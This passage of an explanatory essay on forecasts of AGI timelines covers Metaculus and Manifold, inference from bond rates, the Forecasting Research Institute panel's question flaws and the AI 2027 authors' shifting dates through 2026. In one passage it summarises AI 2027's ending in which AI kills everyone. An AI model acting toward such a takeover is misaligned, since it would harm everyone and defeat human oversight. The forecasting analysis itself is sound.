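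Manifold and Metaculus both forecast the first general AI system using the same criteria, but they display different statistics. In April 2026, Manifold displayed an expected year, or mean, of 2036, while the Metaculus median had been about 2033 earlier in the year. The mean of the Metaculus forecast would also be later than 2033, because the forecast is skewed towards later dates. In late 2025, its 75 percent date was twelve years after the median, while its 25 percent date was less than five years before. The two groups may therefore have disagreed very little.

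A median date can also seem to disagree with a market probability when the two forecasts are close. In March 2025, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29 percent. The Metaculus median that July was May 2027, which sounds much more cautious, but the same distribution gave a 25 percent chance by 28 December 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Manifold market depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived.

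The survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 gave a date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that outdo people at every task. That date comes from an average of researchers' probability curves. Metaculus gives the median of volunteers' curves for a system that passes four tests. The gap between the two dates reflects differences in the groups' opinions, the definitions and the methods of combining answers, as well as almost two years of news between the forecasts.

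### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and its prices may also depend on what people expect from AI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed inferring those expectations from long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Because long-term real rates were low, the economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

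A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let P be the probability that, by the time a bond matures in T years, the saver will be so rich or so dead that the money is worth almost nothing to her. She will then want an extra yearly return of about

−ln(1 − P)/T

On a thirty-year bond, a 40 percent chance of transformative AI adds 1.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate, which would be hard to miss. A 10 percent chance adds only 0.35 points, which government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide. So low rates are decent evidence against investors thinking transformative AI probable, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10 percent chance.

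The method assumes that enough investors have thought about AI and traded on their views, and that they save less when they expect to be richer. Someone who expects AI to take her job and enrich the owners of capital might save more, which would push rates down. One advantage over a bet on AGI is that an investor can profit before it arrives, as soon as other investors adopt her view and bond prices fall.

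Company spending seems to point the other way. Sarma and colleagues treat large technology firms' investment in AI infrastructure, then more than $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast. They concede that the firms making the boldest predictions are often the ones spending the most, so the spending isn't independent of the predictions. A firm may also build data centres mainly to keep a rival from reaching AGI first. It could do so whether it gave AGI a 10 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, so nobody can infer a probability from the spending.

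### Are the numbers worth anything?

Some critics think these forecasts try to measure something that doesn't exist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They were discussing the probability that AI causes human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to arrival dates. An insurer can base a probability on a reference class of similar past events, and an astronomer can use a tested theory to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and have no track record on comparable events that would justify trusting their intuition. In their view, a government should not restrict what people do based on numbers that reasonable people can reject.

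AGI forecasts have varied widely with their assumptions and inputs. In Davidson's analysis, plausible choices of reference class gave probabilities of AGI by 2036 from 1 to 18 percent. In Cotra's model, the closest thing to a theory of AGI timelines, one poor input shifted the dates by about a decade.

Metaculus has a track record on shorter-term questions, but it is weaker on AI. Its usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The community scored 0.108 on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021, while an analysis of its yes-or-no questions about AI found a score of 0.207. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the AI score is only modestly better than answering 50 percent every time. Even a good record on questions about next year's models would not prove that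 anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make the same judgement but express it in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

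Decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if AGI arrives by 2035. Paying for it makes financial sense only if the chance of AGI by then is above 2 percent. A minister who rejects it on financial grounds has implicitly judged the chance to be lower, even if she puts no stock in forecasting.

This reply seems right but incomplete. The minister needs only to decide whether her probability is above or below 2 percent, and an argument about hidden judgements doesn't make a panel's "20.5 percent" accurate. The reply also leaves the critics' concern about authority unanswered, because a guess with a decimal point looks more like a measurement than the same guess in words.

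In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of predictions of specific years as "low", because the forecasters have no track record and the results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. They rate the robustness of the general shift towards earlier dates as "high". These ratings concern the consistency and independence of the signals, not their accuracy. The independence is doubtful, since Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

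They also consider the more basic objection that AGI is not a single threshold. AI may write expert code and still fail at elementary physics, so a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. They answer that "every task at expert level" is still a coherent target even if progress is uneven. They take more seriously the possibility that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data might not settle the disagreement.

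The review changes the survey's definition of full automation of labor by describing it as requiring economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to disregard. According to the review, language models did most of the drafting, and people directed, checked and revised it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely. They also want more conditional forecasts, because a government cannot learn from "a 20 percent chance" whether its actions would change the figure. Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. Others depend on the date. For example, waiting to see what happens to jobs before retraining workers makes sense only if there will be time to react. A labour ministry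 that chooses to wait has already judged early arrival unlikely, and its critics could challenge that judgement more easily if it had written down a probability.

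## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began surveying the same group of people about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group and its first three surveys, or waves. After those three waves, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 AI policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

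Earlier expert surveys mostly recruited authors from AI conferences. The institute wanted people whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff at leading AI companies and think-tank analysts. Of the 4,013 people on its lists, 280, or 7 percent, completed a survey. Most of the other participants presumably joined through recommendations. If the institute invited everyone on the lists, its response rate was less than half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though it also asked for a much larger commitment.

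The respondents differed somewhat from the people invited. About 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to improve the world, compared with 14 percent of invitees. Employees of top AI labs made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. The institute weights the answers to correct for such differences, and this barely changes the results. But weighting can't correct for traits the institute didn't record, such as a belief that forecasting AI is pointless.

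Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and everyone can win prizes for accuracy. The waves have run slightly less often than monthly. The fourth ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The ninth ended in June 2026, a year after the project began.

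The Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same people, so it can separate changes of mind from changes in who answers. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. As with dates for AGI, the same change can look quite different in the mean and the mode.

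Many of the panel's questions will have answers that anyone can look up, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses. Others, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid" by 2030, will have no official answer. For these, the institute plans to ask the panelists for their verdict when the time comes and score the earlier forecasts against it. Researchers call this intersubjective resolution. It lets the institute reward accuracy on such questions, but it also means that panelists are forecasting one another's opinions.

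### Twenty-three percent of the panel

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

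In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not given a probability. A panelist who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30 whether she is 99 percent sure or only 51 percent sure, because she has no way to state her confidence. Bouchard compares this to predicting that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote, which could be consistent with a 70 or a 90 percent chance of his winning the election.

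In Bouchard's example, both panelists give the share they think most likely. The institute's scoring rule rewards a slightly different answer, according to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post named after the panel's acronym. The rule penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share that she thinks would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower:

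expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or 36 percent. If the institute penalised the size of the error instead of its square, her best answer would be 20 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case. Neither answer equals the 23 percent chance she gives rapid progress.

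If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, a is 100 and b is 0, and her answer does equal her probability. With other expectations about the panel, an answer of 23 percent can imply very different probabilities:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
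| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Even this conversion assumes that the panelists understood the question. It ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said in a comment that he had misread it. As titotal points out, the institute's report described the answers inconsistently. The questionnaire asked for a share of panelists, but a footnote described the answers as probabilities of what the panel would choose, and the main text presented them as probabilities of rapid progress. Some panelists probably made the same mistakes, so it is unclear what the average of 23 percent measures.

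By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the online post announcing it to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the criticism had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. Titotal accepted that this was fair, as the problem affected one question out of 18, but thought that question was key for readers who want to know whether AI will soon transform the world.

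The institute asked about votes mainly because it could score the answers. Karger also argued that asking this way helps separate a panelist's own view from the group's. A stubborn panelist might call progress "rapid" whatever happens, yet still forecast accurately what his colleagues will say. But one number can't separate the two views. A panelist may answer 50 percent because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or because she thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking for her own probability first and then for her prediction of the votes. Most readers want the first answer, though the institute could score only the second.

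### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard separately objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can produce a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major record label's. Robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. There was no scenario in which progress nearly stopped. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

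Bouchard worries that the label "slow" could act as an anchor. A panelist who sees all this described as slow progress may treat it as the least she should expect and raise her other estimates. As evidence that the scenario was too ambitious, Bouchard cited a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. This evidence is fairly weak because the Metaculus question includes many requirements that the slow scenario lacks.

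One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered any future with less progress than the scenario described. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" in its results. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. The author also defended using only three scenarios, saying that more would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. These points make the question easier to defend but don't rule out anchoring. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to give some panelists a version that included stagnation.

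A later survey used almost the same scenarios but asked people directly for their own probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the average economist gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 38.6 percent for slow progress. The panel's experts had expected only 28 percent of panelists to choose slow. The difference could come from the wording, but the surveys also differed in timing, and the panel's figure includes other experts as well as economists. The later survey at least shows that researchers can ask a large group for probabilities directly. The researchers needed these probabilities to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how a given improvement would affect the economy.

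### "AGI by 2050", if it comes before 2100

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. This time the vote was part of the event to which panelists assigned a probability, so their answers are actual probabilities.

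For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

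In the introduction to the institute's article, a footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines" gives a different definition. It sets the date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard of performance is higher, but the definition has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. The two-part definition accompanies the question about the panel's agreement, so it is the one to quote with the results.

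The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. In a heading, the institute summarizes this as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. It explains below the heading that the date is conditional, but a reader who sees only the heading will probably take it to mean an unconditional 50 percent chance by 2050.

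To remove the condition, multiply each of these percentages by 0.80, the chance that the panel agrees before 2100 at all:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So "AGI by 2050" corresponds to a probability of about 40 percent. The unconditional median comes when the conditional curve reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.80 × 62.5 = 50. That is halfway between the curve's 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the median in 2057 or 2058. Leaving out the condition makes the median date seven or eight years too early.

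The remaining 20 percent covers every future in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100. AGI might arrive later or never. It might also exist without convincing most of the panel, or the panel might not last that long. The forecast therefore has no unconditional 90 percent date, although someone who saw only the conditional dates might expect one late this century.

Respondents to earlier surveys may have forgotten their doubts when they named a year. The institute's panelists are less likely to do so because it asks about the probability and the date separately. Readers have to combine the two answers themselves.

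### Why 40 percent is only approximate

The institute published the median of the experts' probabilities and the medians of their conditional dates. Multiplying two medians does not necessarily give the median expert's actual view, because the person in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other. Suppose there were only three panelists:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
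| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40 percent, the same as in the real survey. But none of the three gives 40 percent by 2050, and the median of their unconditional forecasts is 28.5 percent. If the panelists who were most confident of AGI this century also expected it earliest, the calculation would be exact, because the same person would be in the middle of both lists. That pattern seems plausible, so 40 percent is probably close. The institute could check by multiplying each expert's answers together before taking the median.

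The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates how much the experts disagree. It runs from the median of their 25 percent dates to the median of their 75 percent dates, so it describes how uncertain a typical expert is. Murphy and colleagues also pool the experts' full distributions in a way that counts both individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the total variation, so a pooled range for AGI would probably be wider.

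Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 percent, and their conditional median of 2047 was slightly earlier than the experts'. By the same calculation, they give about a 40 percent chance by 2047. If their probability then rises as fast as the experts', their unconditional median is 2054 or 2055. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 20.5 percent chance of AGI by 2050, but one philosopher was to decide how that question resolved.

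All these figures depend partly on how panelists think the panel will vote. Suppose a panelist thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100, but expects the majority to be wrong one time in ten whether it exists or not. She should give a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 74 percent, that the panel will agree AGI exists. The panel could also agree later than AGI arrives, because it may take years of use before most panelists accept that a system can outperform strong professionals in every such occupation.

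The institute hopes that questions about the near future will show whose distant forecasts deserve more trust. One early result concerns the length of software tasks AI can complete, which the research group METR measures by the time a human expert would need. When the survey's eighth wave opened, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is below the experts' forecast, but with more than seven months of the year left, it suggests they underestimated the pace of progress. One such result is weak evidence about a date as distant as 2050.

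### Later waves and dropped conditions

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents again gave a probability and a conditional date, this time for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by 2050. If it does happen by 2050, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives unconditional probabilities of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. Superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance by 2050 and the same conditional dates, so their unconditional probabilities are about 18 and 35 percent.

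In the same article, experts put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 at 50 percent. This forecast is unconditional. A reader might think "50 percent by 2035" for the harmful event has the same form, but that forecast is conditional and amounts to only a 31 percent chance of the event by 2035.

The definition of the restriction soon mattered too. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count as the restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

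Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters from which the panel recruits, also objected to lost detail in the institute's summary of the fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026. The company argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat their benchmark, and that the summary left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in whether AI overtakes its forecasters, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

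In the tenth wave, the panel considered possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a ten-year jump in life expectancy as one way rapid AI progress could change the world. A headline about the extra ten years that didn't mention rapid progress would leave out a scenario that many of the experts may consider unlikely.

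## AI 2027 and the year in its title, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast of these years, is written as a story. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and go on to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The story has two endings, one in which people slow the race down and one in which they don't and AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

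The title gives a year without a probability, and many readers took it as the year the authors expected AGI. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

### How the scenario got its year

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. That was in January 2024, when his median was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, but the scenario's dates stayed the same. He changed his forecast mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how far AI would still have to go after mastering existing benchmarks.

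Lifland also says that adding detail to such a story makes it less likely to come true but gives people specific claims to think through, even if any particular claim is unlikely.

The word "mode" caused some confusion. In a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the authors wrote that the scenario was faster than the group's medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. A reader objected that Kokotajlo seemed to use "mode" to mean a way of writing the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. A scenario written this way will usually finish too early.

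Suppose a scenario has four independent stages, each most likely to take six months but with a long tail of slower outcomes. If each stage's duration follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2, a writer who gives every stage its most likely duration will produce a two-year scenario. The most likely total duration is three and a half years, the median is a little over 3.8 years, and the chance of finishing within two years is only 5 percent.

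The author replied that for dates the group meant the most likely year. The objection still has some force, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time. If they hadn't also checked its overall length against their forecasts, this method would probably have given them an even earlier date.

### A postponement in the newspapers

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, produced a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported its results as a delay. The Guardian's headline in January 2026 was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The story also ran in Romania, where Antena 3's headline, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, means "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", and in Hungary, where Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI,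 halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) means "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world has to be postponed".

Antena 3 mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team had later dates in mind. It then compares the 2027 date for AI that can program entirely on its own with a new estimate of the early 2030s, and gives 2034 for superintelligence. Qubit says AI could improve itself in the early 2030s at the earliest, although the forecasters gave a substantial chance that this would happen sooner.

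The AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which names articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror and criticises the Washington Post. Some of the articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a date from the new model and attributed that date to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed the date by default, but it was based on Lifland's assumptions, as the site noted in a corner of the page. The group has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default.

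The apparent delay therefore combined a change of statistic with a change of forecaster. Comparing each forecast with its own predecessor gives smaller shifts:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
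| Old modal year against the model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. He had written in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his group's timelines had become a bit longer. But a reader who took 2027, the year in the title, as his old forecast and 2034 as his new one would have greatly overestimated how much he had changed his mind.

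### A model run with every input at its median

The AI Futures Project calls the model's 2034 date the "arrival date with median parameters". This date is neither a mode nor a median, and the project warns that it can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs.

A forecasting model needs inputs, such as how quickly AI is speeding up programmers, and the forecaster is unsure of most of them. She can give a range for each input and run the model thousands of times, drawing random values from those ranges each time. The median date is the middle result. Or she can set every input to its median and run the model once, which is quicker and easier to show on a website.

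The two methods agree when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, but they may disagree when several inputs are uncertain. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, and a forecaster gives each a constant hazard rate and a median arrival time of five years. A single run with both breakthroughs at their medians puts AGI five years away. But each breakthrough has only a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, so the chance of having both is 25 percent. The median of many runs is 8.9 years.

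If either breakthrough would be enough, the single run still gives five years, but the median of many runs falls to two and a half. The AI Futures Model is more complicated than either case, because when AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. It would be hard to guess in advance whether the model's single-run date was too early or too late.

Neither date has to match what the forecaster believes. The authors also publish "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which they adjust the model's results for what it omits. In January 2026, Lifland's adjusted date for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the result from his version of the model. His adjusted date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's result, because the model left out the automation of hardware research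 and of the wider economy.

### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

The correction includes a history of both men's AGI medians. Lifland had to reconstruct parts of it, because Kokotajlo had not always stated a median:

| Date | What Kokotajlo had stated | Median in the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 30 percent by 2040 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 40 percent by 2040 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | About 50 percent by 2030, for a "point of no return" | 2030 |
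| August 2021 | A median | 2029 |
| December 2022 | A median | 2027 |
| February 2025 | A median | 2028 |
| August 2025 | A median | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | A median | December 2030 |

The history marks the first two conversions as guesses. With a constant hazard, a 30 percent chance by the end of 2040 would have put the 2018 median at about 2062 instead of 2070, and a 40 percent chance would have put the 2020 median at about 2048 instead of 2050. The later dates imply that Kokotajlo expected the hazard to fall after 2040, from about 1.6 to 1.1 percent a year in the 2018 forecast and from 2.4 to 1.9 percent in the 2020 one. They could also mean that he left some probability for "never". He may well have had no definite view about the 2060s.

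His stated probability for 2040 rose by ten percentage points between 2018 and early 2020. The history converts this rise into a median 20 years earlier, whereas a constant hazard would make it 14 years earlier. Neither figure is wrong, but a graph of the medians doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the conversion.

The next drop, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, is just as large, and the event being forecast changed at the same time. A point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out, could come before or after AGI. Kokotajlo's other statements from the period suggest that he had also come to expect AGI much sooner, since he gave it a median of 2029 the following summer. In his 2023 discussion with Cotra and Erdil, his median for the automation of remote work was also 2027.

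Lifland's earliest recorded median, from 2021, was 2060. At the time, his views roughly matched Karnofsky's three probabilities, and he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. His median fell to 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by the end of 2025. He says he no longer remembers exactly why he made two of these changes.

### From automated coders to automated researchers

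In April 2026, three months after newspapers announced a delay, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder earlier again, to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reported a similar shift for Lifland. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three authors had these dates for the same milestone:

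| Author | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't quite agree about the near future, even though their 10 percent dates for an Automated Coder are only five months apart. Linear interpolation gives Kokotajlo about a 30 percent chance of one by June 2027, three times Lifland's figure. Their 90 percent dates are forty years apart.

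The August forecast rests partly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

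But present uplift is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

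May 2028 also comes from a single run with median inputs, and Kokotajlo's actual median was six months earlier. His full forecast allows for AI speeding up its own development and draws on two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The authors concede in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views.

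Halstead adjusted his forecast in the other direction. His version of the model gave about a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60 and 80 percent.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. Earlier supplements had implied that the forecasts allowed for political or other non-technical slowdowns, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors hadn't thought much about this and that some had assumed the forecasts excluded such slowdowns. From August, all their forecasts are conditional on progress running as fast as is technically feasible, which the authors consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The January and August dates aren't exactly comparable, because some of the January ones may have allowed for slowdowns.

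In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the milestone again, focusing on a Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially.

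They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This is what they mean by AGI, so the figure can be compared with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave only 27 percent by 2028. By this comparison, too, the forecast dates had moved much closer.

The main reason was a METR report released on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that events were moving at only 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large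 speed-up by November.

The update used only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because those runs were accelerating less quickly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3, and runs with such a low value would presumably give later dates too.

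The evidence behind the estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. He found that the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. This finding seriously challenges forecasts based on task length. It bears less directly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and Naam uses little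 or no data from Anthropic.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He thought some people were treating a realistic possibility as a baseline.

The update's full title adds "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The word "likely" and the condition about a slowdown appear only a few paragraphs later. In January the authors had criticised newspapers for implying that they were confident about 2027, but their own November headline could easily give the same impression. The condition matters because many of the people alarmed by the forecast want companies to slow down. If companies do so and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that outcome will not show whether the forecast was right.

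### What one uneventful year does

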